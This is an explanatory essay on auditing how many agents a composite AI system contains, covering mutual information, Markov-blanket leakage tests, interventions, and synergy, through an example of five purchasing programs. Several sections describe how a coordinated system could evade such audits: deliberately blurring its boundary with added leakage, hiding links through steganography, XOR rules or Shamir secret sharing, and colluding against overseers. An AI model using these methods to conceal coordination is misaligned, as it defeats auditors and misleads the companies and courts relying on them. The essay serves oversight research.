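# Could a coordinated AI system hide that it is one agent?

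## What an agency audit asks, and two ways it could miss a single agent

An agency audit is an attempt to determine how many agents an AI system contains and which components belong to each. An agent here is anything that acts to bring about a fairly coherent set of goals, whether it is one program or several working as one. The question has become practical because companies now build AI systems in which a main model splits a request into subtasks and hands them to other models, some from other firms. These are composite systems, meaning systems of several components (models, programs, accounts or copies of one model) that may or may not act as one agent. A composite system has unity if its components together pursue one goal or if something steers them as one. An auditor can see unity where there is none, or overlook unity that is there and so mistake one agent for several, or for no agent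 at all.

### Five programs and a bad order

Suppose a company buys its spare parts through five programs. One looks for suppliers, one negotiates prices, one places orders, one reviews each order before payment, and one checks each month's spending for signs of fraud. The company's diagram shows them as five separate boxes. One month the company pays double the going rate for four hundred pumps it doesn't need, and neither reviewing program flags the order.

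The company's conclusion should depend on how many separate agents were involved. Suppose each reviewer misses one bad order in ten. If the two reviewers err independently, a bad order gets past both about one time in a hundred, and the pump order got through by bad luck. If the reviewers act as one agent, the second review adds nothing, and a bad order gets through one time in ten. If they also act as one with the program that placed the order, the order may not have been checked at all.

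Something close to this happened in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), in which an AI shopkeeper named Claudius ran small shops in the company's offices. In the second phase, Claudius had to get financial decisions approved by a second agent, a "CEO" named Seymour Cash. The CEO rejected more than a hundred requests to go easy on customers but approved about eight times as many. Discounts fell by some 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. When an employee proposed a contract fixing the price of a large quantity of onions for January, neither agent saw a problem, and another employee had to point out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. According to Anthropic, the CEO shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots because both ran on the same underlying model. Nothing in the account suggests that the two agents had a common plan, but a reviewer that makes the same mistakes as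 the agent it reviews can be useless as a check even without one.

Blame also depends on how many agents there are. Srinivasan (2026) argues that the emerging liability rules for AI agents assume one agent working alone, though deployed systems no longer work that way. A court can ask which agent failed if five vendors supplied five separate ones, but if one agent ran through all five products, the court would do better to ask who set its goal. Boer and Sileno argue in *Anchoring Distributed Agency* that when engineers divide up a distributed system, they also divide up powers, duties and the burden of producing evidence. A firm that runs its purchasing as five programs has therefore decided, perhaps without meaning to, who will have to explain its purchases.

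*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) is the fullest legal treatment, and it separates two tasks. "Thin" identity ties each action of an AI to some responsible human. "Thick" identity sorts AI entities into units with stable, coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on the unit that misbehaved. The paper explains the need for thick identity with identical twins, Anna and Betty, in two versions that differ only in the structure of the twins' goals. In the first, Anna gets the blame whatever happens, and Betty does not care about Anna. Punishing Anna then does nothing to deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. In the second, each twin is content as long as either of them gets what she wants. Anna will confess to what Betty did, accept the punishment, and sign her assets over to Betty before anyone can seize them, so the law has to treat the twins as one agent.

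Switching a system off raises the same issue. Arbel and colleagues observe that if all running copies of a model share one goal, ending a single conversation barely affects the agent, because many other copies keep running. If each conversation is an agent with its own aim, ending it shuts that agent down, and the agent may have reason to resist. The issue also affects security teams. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) report a finding by Makins and colleagues (2026) that monitors which judge model instances one at a time do worse unless the defender knows which instances belong together.

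### No established procedure

"Agency audit" is not the name of an established procedure, and no official body appears to run one. The nearest official work takes the number of agents as given. In the United States, the *AI Agent Standards Initiative* of NIST, the national standards institute, promotes industry-led standards and open protocols for agents. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) also lists research on agent security and identity. That research comes closest to an agency audit, but giving an agent an identity requires someone to have already decided what counts as one agent. In Britain, the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement published in October by the regulators for competition, finance, data protection and communications, covers how existing law applies to personal AI agents.

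The most direct attempt to build the tools is a research project by Gunnar Zarncke, who runs the German AI alignment nonprofit aintelope. He proposes to find agents in data that doesn't label which variables belong to which agent. *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, the Foresight Institute's page for the project's 2026 grant, names regulators as intended users, who could then detect agents "independent of their designers words". Today a customer mostly has to rely on the designer's word, such as the diagram with five boxes. Zarncke's method looks for groups of variables with a statistical boundary around them, so its results are only as good as a handful of measurements.

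### Measuring dependence

The basic quantity is mutual information: how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, in bits. For two variables X and Y,

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) · log₂ [ p(x,y) / ( p(x) · p(y) ) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. Let two programs, A and B, each either buy or wait every day, and let each buy on half of all days. If they decide separately, A's choice is no guide to B's, and the mutual information is 0 bits. If they always do the same thing, A's choice settles B's completely, and it is 1 bit. If they agree nine days out of ten, it comes to about 0.53 bits.

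Dependence alone does not show that two programs are parts of the same agent. Suppose programs A and B watch the same price feed. On half the days the price is low, and each program buys with probability 0.9. On the other days, each buys with probability 0.1. Given the price, they choose independently. They will still agree on 82% of days, for a mutual information of about 0.32 bits. But if the auditor sorts the days by price, A's choice no longer helps predict B's within either group. This is called conditional independence, written I(A;B | price) = 0. An auditor who didn't know about the price feed might well group the two programs as one agent.

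The same idea gives a definition of a boundary. The auditor sorts everything in the data into a system's inside, its inputs, its outputs, and the outside. The inputs and outputs form a Markov blanket if, once they are known, the inside and the outside are statistically independent:

I(inside ; outside | inputs, outputs) = 0.

For the program that places orders, the inside is its memory and plans, the inputs are prices and messages, the outputs are orders, and the outside is the rest of the world, including the other four programs. Information leakage is any dependence between inside and outside that remains after the auditor has accounted for inputs and outputs. Suppose the ordering program and a reviewer both store the same daily yes or no from a file missing from the auditor's list of inputs. If the two answers are equally likely and nothing in the programs' known inputs and outputs reveals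 which one they stored, one bit of leakage remains. Real systems never reach exactly zero leakage, so the auditor has to choose how much to tolerate.

All of these methods rely on observation. An intervention, which deliberately sets or changes part of the system, can settle questions that observation leaves open. In the price-feed example, B buys on 82% of the days when A buys and 18% of the days when A waits, so it looks as if A might be leading. If the auditor instead decides A's move by tossing a coin, B still buys half the time whichever way the coin lands, so A does not drive B. In the usual notation, P(B | A) is the probability of B's move given A's observed move, and P(B | do(A)) is the probability of B's move when someone sets A's move.

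The auditor cannot use the coin toss to tell an innocent price feed from a hidden controller that gives both programs their orders, because in both cases B does not respond to what the auditor forces A to do. To distinguish them, the auditor has to find the common cause, change it, and see what the programs do.

Each of these measurements yields a score, and someone has to decide which scores are suspicious. The false-alarm rate is the share of innocent cases that a test flags. Even a 1% rate can produce many false alarms. A firm with two hundred programs has 19,900 pairs, so if no pair is linked, the test will still flag about 199 of them.

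Researchers often report a different figure, the AUROC, which is the chance that a test scores a random guilty case above a random innocent one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. If two guilty cases score 9 and 4, and two innocent ones score 6 and 1, the guilty case scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. The AUROC doesn't require a threshold, so it is useful for comparing tests but a poor guide to how an alarm will perform. One detector that Mohsin and Rahman built to catch secret cooperation between language models had an AUROC of 0.91, but it caught 45% of the attempts when the threshold was set to allow one false alarm per hundred innocent cases.

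### Blurred boundaries and hidden links

With these measures in hand, there are two ways in which an audit could miss that the five purchasing programs are one agent.

One way an audit could miss a single agent is that the agent's boundary is blurred. The auditor suspects the five programs, draws a line around them and measures leakage across it. The leakage is high because the programs swap data all day with the accounting software, the suppliers' systems and the staff, much of it through channels that nobody has listed as inputs or outputs. The auditor concludes that the five are not a unit but part of the company's general traffic. The ties among them may be visible the whole time, but the added leakage hides the group's boundary by making the system look like part of its surroundings.

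An audit could also miss a single agent because the links between its parts are hidden. The auditor finds five programs, each with a clear boundary and few visible connections to the others, and reports five agents. The links may run through a shared file the auditor didn't measure, or through steganography, the hiding of a message inside one that looks ordinary. They may also be in variables the auditor measured but compared only two at a time. Suppose two programs each buy or wait according to independent fair coin tosses, and a third buys exactly when one of them buys and the other waits. Every pair of programs then has zero mutual information, but any two together determine the third. Checking pairs can't detect this kind of information, called synergy, which several components give jointly and none gives alone.

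Tolerating more leakage makes the first failure less likely, because a group with a blurred edge can then pass as a unit. But it makes the second more likely, because each of five secretly linked programs can also pass as a unit by itself. A stricter tolerance has the opposite effects, so changing the threshold cannot fix both failures. An auditor worried about hidden links needs other variables, or interventions, more than a more finely tuned threshold.

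### Why unity might not show

Either failure can happen by accident. In Project Vend, a shopkeeper and its supervisor had separate names and jobs but ran on the same model. A company that buys five products from five vendors may not know that all five run on the same model or read the same database. In such a case no one has falsified the paperwork, and an auditor who asks the vendors which model and database they use will probably get the answer.

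Training can also unify agents as a side effect. Collusion, meaning coordination by some agents toward an end that the operator did not approve, can arise without anyone asking for it. Mohsin and Rahman cite three settings in which researchers have seen this happen: among agents trained against an overseer, among AI trading agents, and among agents that review each other's work. The last is a concern for a company with two reviewing programs. Here too the paperwork is honest, but it omits the tie between the agents because nobody knew about it.

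An operator may want an audit to miscount its agents. Arbel and colleagues point out that everyone who makes or uses AI agents runs some risk of liability, and so has a reason to keep the agents' actions hard to trace. People already hide their actions behind layers of subsidiaries, and they estimate that starting another copy of a model is millions of times easier than creating a corporate identity. An auditor who suspects the operator cannot rely on documents, but may still be able to rely on the programs' behaviour, because the programs may have no information about the audit and no goal that depends on its result.

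The remaining possibility is that the system deliberately hides that it is one agent. Twins who are happy as long as one of them succeeds have good reason to look like strangers, and so does a composite system whose goal survives the loss of any one part. Reasoning from incentives, Arbel and colleagues expect that AIs whose actions could bring liability will try to obscure who was involved. This would be difficult, because the system must have some grasp that an audit exists and what it measures, and its parts must all keep up the same pretence. But if a system can do this, it is the worst case for the auditor, because the agent would also be choosing how to behave during the test.

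### Is there a fact to hide?

There is a serious case that a system has no definite number of agents for an audit to get right or wrong, although all of the above assumes that it does. Agents sit inside other agents, as departments do in a corporation and officials do in a state. Jan Kulveit, in *Hierarchical Agency*, wants a mathematical theory of such nesting and admits that he has no satisfactory answer to what separates a real higher-level agent from a crowd of smaller ones. His working test is whether it is useful to treat the collective as having beliefs and aims, which depends on one's purpose. IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, was a collection of competing question-answering components, as Boer and Sileno recount, but the audience sensibly saw it as one contestant.

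The hardware and the code don't settle how many agents there are, either. *The Pando Problem* uses the example of an aspen grove whose trunks all share the same genes. By that standard the grove is one organism, but a cutting planted miles away would also be part of it, and a forester deciding what to fell would still count trunks. Shared weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are the obvious AI counterpart of shared genes, and they are no better a guide to counting agents. *Different senses in which two AIs can be the same* describes a single model that is trained one way when it writes code and another way when it criticises code. If the model can tell which situation it is in, its behaviour in the two may differ so much that it helps to think of two agents.

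Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, turn such cases into a general argument. They start from an account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to that goal. They argue that whether a system meets any of these conditions depends on a prior choice by the observer. An observer can count a stick in a person's hand as inside or outside that person's boundary. Whether something is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables the observer includes. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees perfectly fits the goal "set the room to 20 degrees", so calling its behaviour goal-directed in any interesting sense requires a further rule about which goals count. And one observer may see adaptation in every change of output where another sees a fixed rule. The argument is philosophical,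 and they leave a formal proof to later work, but it would create a problem for audits, because the five programs would be five agents in one frame and one agent in another, and there would be no frame-independent fact about their number to conceal.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) replies in a footnote that this makes agency depend on perspective instead of being an objective feature of the system. That is true, but it restates the conclusion without giving a reason to reject it.

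A better reply gives up the word "agent" and keeps the measurements. Renaming variables, or recoding them one-to-one, leaves mutual information exactly where it was. Redrawing the groups changes the numbers, but within limits: for any components A, B and C,

I(A,B ; C) ≥ I(A ; C),

so enlarging a group can never reduce its dependence on something that stays outside. If the new grouping puts A and C on the same side of the line, their dependence becomes internal to the group, and it is still there. The one way to make it vanish from the data is to leave a variable out or to record it too coarsely, say by keeping monthly totals of daily orders. That changes what the auditor can see and has no effect on the programs. Control is just as stubborn. If stopping one process halts all five programs, or if editing one instruction sends all five to a different supplier, then this is so whether one speaks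 of a single agent or of five.

Even when agents are nested, the question "is this group an agent?" can have a definite answer at each level at once. A reader's review of Kulveit's essay shows this with a toy model that treats every set of components separately. In the model, a choice has intent if some combination of beliefs and preferences would make it the single best choice. Suppose two players can each pick heads, tails or a coin toss, and both toss. Each player can have intent, because tossing is best for a player who wants the coins to match and believes the other will counter any definite choice. The pair has no intent, because no preference over the results makes two random coins better than every definite pair of faces. If both players make definite choices, each has intent and so does the pair. As the reviewer says, the model is far too simple for real software.

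Abel and colleagues are still partly right, because the number of agents an audit reports depends on a decision about what to count. A shared price feed and a shared controller are both common causes, so somebody has to choose which kind of steering matters and for what purpose, and an auditor should state that choice openly. But the company with the pumps doesn't need the number. It needs to know whether its reviewers would have stopped an order that the buying program was set on and the evidence did not support. That question has an answer in every frame, and a vendor or a system could hide it from the company.

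## Testing for a boundary by measuring information leakage

An auditor who does not trust the company's diagram can look for boundaries in the data. They record everything the five purchasing programs do, sort the recorded variables into groups, and check whether each group has a statistical boundary around it. A group with a boundary may be a single agent, but the boundary alone does not prove it. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (Biehl, 2017) gives the soap bubble as an example of something that holds together as a unit without being an agent.

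### From a definition to an algorithm

The survey *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) gives the standard statistical definition of a boundary for systems whose causal relationships are known. This boundary, called a variable's Markov blanket, consists of the variable's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects.

An auditor usually doesn't know the causes. A log of the purchasing programs is a table with a column for each variable and a row for each moment, and the auditor has to work out from the numbers which columns depend on which. Zarncke's method for finding agents in unlabelled data does this with a version of the blanket condition that runs forward in time. Let M be the internal variables of a group, S its inputs, A its outputs and E everything outside it, and let a prime mark the next moment. The group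 has a perfect boundary if

I(M′ ; E′ | M, S, A) = 0.

An observer who already knows the group's present state, inputs and outputs then gains nothing, when predicting its next internal state, from also learning what happens next outside. Zarncke points out that an agent whose boundary didn't leak could neither learn from its environment nor cooperate with anyone, so he allows a small amount of leakage, ε:

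I(M′ ; E′ | M, S, A) ≤ ε.

The algorithm has five steps:

1. Filter the variables, keeping those that are active.
2. Measure the mutual information between variables and sort them into N clusters, so that variables that predict each other well end up together.
3. Test whether each cluster meets the blanket condition up to ε.
4. If the test fails, reduce N and return to step 2.
5. Once the clusters pass, label the variables in each one as inputs, outputs or internal, and label everything else as external.

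The clustering in step 2 is agglomerative: it starts with every variable alone and repeatedly joins the two closest clusters. Reducing N by one therefore joins two clusters and leaves the others unchanged. So the algorithm can correct a grouping that is too fine, but not one that is too coarse. No later step checks whether a cluster that passes should have been two.

### What the simulations showed

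Zarncke tried the algorithm on simulated worlds in which simple controllers, each with a few states and fixed rules, share an environment. The algorithm quickly merged controllers that shared resources or interacted in some other way. He thinks this makes sense, because such controllers are not independent, and a strict blanket condition requires independence. But it is a problem for an audit. The five purchasing programs pass orders to each other all day, so the algorithm could merge them into one agent whether or not they act as one.

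The algorithm also counted separate devices as one agent if they did exactly the same thing. Zarncke's example is a set of solar panels in different places that all respond to sunlight in the same way. The clustering groups them because their readings match, and the blanket test then confirms the cluster because nothing outside it helps to predict what is inside. Two reviewing programs that run on the same model and read the same orders could come out as one agent for the same reason. This result might be useful to the company with the pumps, since a second reviewer that always makes the same mistakes as the first adds no further check, but it would be wrong for a court that wanted to know whether the two had a common plan.

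Variables that rarely changed often got the wrong label unless the recording was long. Zarncke redesigned his controllers to change state more often, and he suggests that a practical version should flag rarely changing variables instead of labelling them. The variable an auditor most wants to find may be one of these. If all five programs follow a special instruction only for orders above a million dollars, that instruction might not show up once in a month of data, and the filter in step 1 could discard it before any test.

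Zarncke acknowledges other limits. An overlooked common cause can lead the auditor to draw a boundary in the wrong place, the system may change while the auditor is recording it, and the computation required grows very quickly with the number of variables. He says the method cannot yet find agents in real-world data.

### Boundaries that move

Zarncke's clusters have fixed members, but the parts of many real systems change over time. Biehl's example is the glider, a pattern that moves across the grid of black and white cells in a simple simulation called the Game of Life. The glider occupies different cells from one moment to the next, so it can't be identified with any fixed set of cells. Similarly, a program may restart on another server every night, and an auditor who records data by server will then find the program's parts in different columns from one day to the next.

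Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, deal with this by letting the labels change over time. At each moment, their algorithm labels every observed element as environment, boundary or interior. An element can't go straight from environment to interior but has to pass through the boundary. Behind the labels are a few summary variables: s for the environment, b for the boundary and z for the interior. Written out from the compact version in Possati (2026), in *Design, Cups, and Blankets*, their rules of change are

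s′ = A₁s + A₂b + noise

b′ = A₃s + A₄b + A₅z + noise

z′ = A₆b + A₇z + noise,

where each A is a table of numbers that the algorithm learns from the data. The first rule has no z in it and the last has no s, so the environment and the interior affect each other only through the boundary.

Zarncke's algorithm tests whether a group is separate from its surroundings, whereas Beck and Ramstead's assumes that the separation exists and looks for the labels that fit it best. Finding a boundary with Beck and Ramstead's algorithm is therefore weak evidence that the boundary is real. They acknowledge this, noting that every microscopic element has a blanket at every moment and that the number of possible blankets grows very rapidly with the size of the system. They choose the labelling that gives the simplest description of the whole system.

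Their experiments show how much depends on that choice. One used a simulated Newton's cradle, the desk toy with five hanging balls. An older method with fixed labels always found one object, centred on the middle ball, however the balls moved. The new algorithm most often labelled the swinging balls as the object, whichever side they were on, and the resting balls as the environment. It also often found a second solution, in which the resting balls were the boundary, the balls swinging on one side were the object, and those swinging on the other side were its environment. By analogy, if two purchasing programs took turns being active, an auditor might see one agent that moves between them, or one agent and its surroundings.

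In a simulated cell, the algorithm found five objects, but two were the membrane at an early and a late stage, and two were the nucleus before and after it tightened. An auditor who counted objects would have counted the membrane and the nucleus twice each. A model that behaves differently after an update could likewise be counted as two agents.

Possati adapted the algorithm to product design by adding requirements, such as what a cup has to do, to the data. When the data were weak, the requirements largely determined which boundary the algorithm found, and if the data were completely uninformative, they would determine it entirely. Someone who audits software using poor logs runs the same risk. If the auditor adds a requirement that the algorithm find something that can place orders, it may find one mainly because of that requirement. The auditor should therefore run the algorithm again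 without the requirement and report both results.

Programs may also act as one only some of the time, for example in the last days of each quarter. *Beyond Stationarity in Time Series* (2026) describes a method that uses Markov blankets to divide a recording into periods with different causal structures, and reports success on synthetic data and on monitoring data from real computer systems. The experiments covered only linear relationships and two or three kinds of period. Moments near a switch between periods were hard to assign, so an auditor might not be able to tell exactly when several programs began to act together.

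### A boundary around a flock

The clearest demonstration of a single boundary around several agents comes from a simulation of birds. In *What the flock knows that the birds do not*, Maisto, Nuzzi and Pezzulo (2025) placed 100 simulated birds on a grid. Each bird chose which of four directions to fly in by watching its neighbours. Within a few steps, many of the birds were flying the same way. The paper shows a Markov blanket around them, with some birds inside the flock, some on its boundary and the rest outside.

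According to the appendix, the researchers drew this blanket from the birds' flight directions, without using leakage. They linked two birds whenever the birds flew in the same direction, and the link was stronger the more often this happened. They then used a standard technique for dividing a network in two, which gave each bird a number. Birds with clearly positive numbers went on one side and birds with clearly negative numbers on the other, while those closest to zero, typically a tenth to a fifth of the total, became the boundary. This method would produce boundary birds even if there were no flock. Birds that chose among four directions at random would still match a quarter of the time, and some of them would always have numbers closest to zero. The picture reasonably summarises which birds fly together, but it does not show that the flock meets the blanket condition.

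Another result in the paper is better evidence that the flock was more than 100 separate birds. Maisto and colleagues made a predator appear at a random place at step 5, before a large flock had formed, and again at step 35. They measured how much the states of two birds revealed about which quarter of the grid the predator was in. Across 1,000 simulations and all 4,950 pairs of birds, individual birds carried no measurable information on average. Pairs carried some information jointly, which is called synergy, but on average the synergy exceeded chance only for the later predator. For that predator, it was still present between birds five squares apart and had disappeared at seven.

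This comparison could have failed, because the researchers used the synergy computed with the predator's positions shuffled as a baseline. But it shows only that the flock carried joint information about the predator, not that the flock had a goal.

### What added leakage does to the verdict

An invented example shows what Zarncke's algorithm does when a group's boundary leaks. Suppose the buying program and one reviewer share a secret yes or no, chosen at random each day with equal odds, and nothing in their known inputs and outputs reveals it. A ledger in the accounting system records the answer correctly 90% of the time. A warehouse thermostat is unrelated to all of these. The auditor tolerates 0.05 bits of leakage.

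With four clusters, one for each variable, the test fails at once, because the buyer and the reviewer share a full bit. The algorithm reduces the number to three and joins the two programs. This is the correct grouping, but it fails as well. The leakage between the programs and the ledger is

1 + 0.9 · log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 · log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.53 bits,

about ten times the limit. So the algorithm goes down to two clusters, with the ledger joining the programs and the thermostat alone, and this grouping passes. If the ledger were right only 60% of the time, it would leak about 0.03 bits, and the algorithm would have stopped at three clusters with the two programs together and the ledger outside. The verdict changes when the ledger's accuracy reaches about 63%.

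The added leakage has hidden the edge of the group without splitting it, because the algorithm responds to each failure by joining clusters and never divides one. Even if the ledger copied the buyer so well that the algorithm joined those two first, the reviewer would still share more than 0.05 bits with them, and the algorithm would have to add it at the next step. If the ledger also feeds a bank's system, and the bank's system feeds others, the cluster can keep growing until it contains everything in the data. It then passes automatically because nothing is left outside it. The auditor gets one enormous "agent" that includes the bank, and learns nothing about the purchasing programs.

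Several small leaks can together make a group fail the test. Ten separate ledgers that are each right 60% of the time, with independent errors, leak about 0.03 bits each but about 0.25 bits together. An auditor who compares the group with one outside variable at a time would see nothing wrong, and would need to compare it with all ten at once to see it fail.

Timing matters too. If the ledger records yesterday's answer instead of today's, Zarncke's formula gives zero leakage, because the formula already takes the group's present state M as known and the ledger's next entry depends on nothing else inside the group. To catch the delayed copy, the auditor can also measure

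I(M ; E′ | S, A, E),

which is how much the group's present state reveals about what happens next outside, beyond what its inputs, its outputs and the present state of the outside already reveal. Alignment researchers sometimes call this exfiltration, and call the corresponding inward flow infiltration. Measuring the two separately helps later, because a ledger that only copies the programs has outward leakage and no inward leakage.

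### Leakage that comes from the measurement

A group with a sound boundary can also fail the test, for example if the auditor treats the wrong variable as part of the boundary. Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, tested the blanket condition on a simulated chemical reaction that forms spots. The spots grow, divide, compete for material and die, so they seem likely to have boundaries. The dependence between a spot's interior and its surroundings was 0.075 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) before any boundary variable was taken into account. If the flow of chemicals across the spot's edge were a blanket, taking it into account should have reduced the dependence, but the dependence rose to 0.130 nats. By contrast, a simpler test that detects only straight-line relationships suggested that the flow removed nearly 40% of the shared variation.

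Pearson's explanation is that the flow is a collider, a variable that two others both affect. Suppose a shipment goes out only if the buying program wants the part and the supplier has it in stock, and that these two conditions are independent and each true half the time. If the auditor sees that the program wanted the part but no shipment went out, the supplier must have been out of stock. Taking the shipment into account therefore creates a dependence of about 0.19 bits between the program's demand and the supplier's stock, even though the two are independent, and the program fails a limit of 0.05 bits. This is why the standard definition of a Markov blanket includes the other causes of a variable's effects. If the auditor adds the supplier's stock to the list of inputs, the false leakage disappears.

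Too little data has a similar effect. Ten yes-or-no inputs and outputs have 1,024 possible combinations, so an auditor with 10,000 observations has only about ten for each, and chance patterns in so few observations look like dependence. The usual estimate of leakage between one internal bit and one outside bit is then about 0.07 bits too high, which is enough to fail a program that leaks nothing. Pearson dealt with this by shuffling the outside values among spots with similar flows and measuring the dependence again. An auditor can shuffle the outside values among days with similar inputs and outputs, measure again, and count only the leakage above the shuffled level.

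The auditor also has to decide how far back to look. Beck and Ramstead note that when a system's inside and outside interact only through its boundary, this generally does not show in snapshots, though it does in full histories. If a program and the ledger both react to last week's price, they will seem to leak into each other when the auditor accounts only for today's price. Including last week's inputs fixes this, but it multiplies the number of input combinations, so the auditor needs far more data.

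### Could a system blur its boundary on purpose?

An operator, or the system itself, might deliberately add leakage to make the purchasing programs hard to distinguish from the accounting software. There appears to be no published test of this disguise, so the rest of this argument is inferred from how the algorithm works.

Disguising a boundary with leakage also helps the auditor predict what is going on inside, because leakage can blur the boundary only if the auditor's measurements pick it up. With a ledger that is right 90% of the time, the auditor can guess the programs' secret answer correctly nine days out of ten. A single copy has to be right at least 63% of the time to fail a limit of 0.05 bits. Even at that accuracy, if the answer stayed the same for 31 days and the ledger's errors were independent, an auditor who went with the most common daily entry would be right more than nine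 times in ten.

The leaked variable may be worthless, however, such as a random number that the programs store and never use. Copying it outside would raise the leakage without revealing any plans. The auditor can check for this in a test copy of the system by replacing the ledger's entries with coin tosses to see whether the programs respond, then changing the number inside the programs to see whether their orders change. If nothing changes in either case, the leak has no function, and the auditor can run the clustering again without the variable to see whether the group now has a boundary.

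If the programs do respond to the ledger, it is one of their inputs, and the auditor should have listed it. The test then takes the ledger into account, and leakage through it no longer counts against the group. A system could make this response part of its disguise, but if the ledger were wrong one day in ten, the programs would act against their own plan on those days, and anyone who could edit the ledger could steer them.

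A lack of response is evidence only about the conditions the auditor tried. If a hundred random entries produce no response, the auditor can be about 95% confident that the programs respond to fewer than 3% of entries like those. They may still respond to a rare one, such as an entry for a very large order. Changing one variable also shows only whether that variable matters. To find out what the programs are trying to achieve, the auditor needs a fuller set of causal experiments.

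### Reporting more than one threshold

There is no standard value for ε. Zarncke suggests choosing it according to how well outside variables predict inside ones, but any single value still produces a single verdict, and the ledger example shows how easily that verdict can change. An auditor should instead run the algorithm over a range of thresholds and report all the results. For the invented example, with the thermostat separate throughout, they would look like this:

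| Leakage tolerated | Ledger right 90% of the time | Ledger right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.03 bits | Buyer, reviewer and ledger together | Buyer, reviewer and ledger together |
| 0.03 to 0.53 bits | Buyer, reviewer and ledger together | Buyer and reviewer together |
| 0.53 to 1 bit | Buyer and reviewer together | Buyer and reviewer together |
| 1 bit or more | All separate | All separate |

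The buyer and the reviewer stay together at every threshold below 1 bit. Above that the test cannot fail, because each variable holds only one bit. The company most needs to know that the two programs belong together, and that finding does not depend on the exact threshold. The ledger's place does depend on it, so the auditor should experiment on the ledger first.

The auditor should also run the test on groups that nobody suspects. When Pearson replaced the thin edge of each spot with a thick band of its surroundings, about as wide as the spot's radius, the interior did become almost independent of what lay beyond the band. But disks of the same size in places with no spot also became almost independent, and they needed a thinner band. The separation was therefore a general property of the chemical mixture. If random sets of variables from the company's payroll and email systems pass as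 easily as the five purchasing programs do, a pass is very weak evidence that the five are one agent.

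## Testing for control that is spread across components

Boundary tests look for variables that predict one another, so they can miss a group whose members individually reveal nothing about a decision they make together. Take two of the purchasing programs, the negotiator and the orderer. Each stores a random bit every morning, 0 or 1 with equal odds, and an order for pumps goes out only if the two bits differ:

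| Negotiator's bit | Orderer's bit | Does the order go out? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No |
| 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | No |

Logicians call this rule exclusive-or, or XOR. The same rule tied together the three coin-tossing programs in the earlier example. If A and B are the two bits and Y is the order,

I(A ; Y) = 0 and I(B ; Y) = 0, but I(A, B ; Y) = 1 bit.

In a third program, the order goes out if an odd number of three bits are 1. Someone who knows two of the bits still has even odds of guessing whether the order goes out. Any single bit or pair therefore gives 0 bits of information about the order, while all three together give 1. The same holds for any number of bits, so if the order depends on ten in this way, any nine give no information about it.

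### Sharing a secret

Cryptographers have used this effect since the 1970s. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) shows how to divide a secret number into n pieces so that any k pieces recover it, while k − 1 pieces leave every possible value equally likely. One of its examples is a company that signs its cheques digitally. Each executive carries one piece of the signing key on a card, and the signing machine needs three cards, so a dishonest executive needs at least two accomplices.

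The method for k = 3 hides the secret D in a curve,

q(x) = D + a₁x + a₂x²,

where a₁ and a₂ are random. Each participant receives the height of the curve at a different point. Three points determine such a curve and two do not. Shamir does the arithmetic modulo a prime number, which means keeping only the remainder after division by it.

Suppose the five purchasing programs share a supplier's number, from 0 to 10, in this way, with 11 as the prime. If D = 4, a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 3, the programs hold 9, 9, 4, 5 and 1. For each of the eleven suppliers, exactly one curve fits the first two pieces, so an auditor who reads only those two learns nothing about which supplier the programs will use. Reading a third piece rules out every supplier except 4.

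If all eleven suppliers are equally likely, the pieces held by any three programs are statistically independent of each other, so an auditor who looks only at the programs' memories has to compare four at a time to detect a connection. An auditor who also records which supplier the company actually used needs to compare only three. The readings must come from the same moment, because Shamir's scheme allows someone to replace all the pieces without changing the secret, and old pieces cannot be combined with new ones to recover it.

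### How likely is perfect concealment?

Tests of single components or pairs can therefore miss joint control entirely, but most forms of joint control are easier to find. Ten yes-or-no rules depend on both of two bits, and in all of them except XOR and its opposite, each bit alone carries some information about the result. For example, if an order needs approval from both reviewers, and each independently approves half the time, one reviewer's vote carries 0.31 bits of information about the result and the two votes together carry 0.81.

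Even XOR hides joint control completely only if each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the negotiator's bit is 1 on 60% of days, the orderer's bit carries about 0.03 bits of information on the order. With a hundred days of records, the auditor would have only about an even chance of noticing this. Joint control that arises by accident will probably leave similar traces in single components or pairs, but joint control can be designed to leave none.

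Some current tools would miss control that is spread across components by design. In *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026) look for coalitions in agents' hidden states, the numbers inside a neural network while it runs. They measure the mutual information between every pair of agents, then split the agents into the two groups with the weakest ties between them. The method recovered groups they had built into simulated teams. But if agents are tied only by an odd-or-even rule, every pairwise measurement is zero apart from noise, so any split is arbitrary. Berg and colleagues acknowledge that their method reduces ties among three or more agents to ties between pairs, and that shared prompts or other common inputs can look like coupling.

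### Dividing information into parts

To look beyond pairs, an auditor needs a way to measure what components reveal only in combination. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed partial information decomposition, which divides what two sources X₁ and X₂ reveal about a target Y into four parts. Redundant information (Red) is available from either source. Unique information (Unq₁ or Unq₂) is available from one source only. The rest is synergy (Syn). The parts have to satisfy

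I(X₁ ; Y) = Red + Unq₁

I(X₂ ; Y) = Red + Unq₂

I(X₁, X₂ ; Y) = Red + Unq₁ + Unq₂ + Syn.

In the XOR example, the first two lines equal zero, so the whole bit is synergy. If both sources are copies of the target, the whole bit is redundant information.

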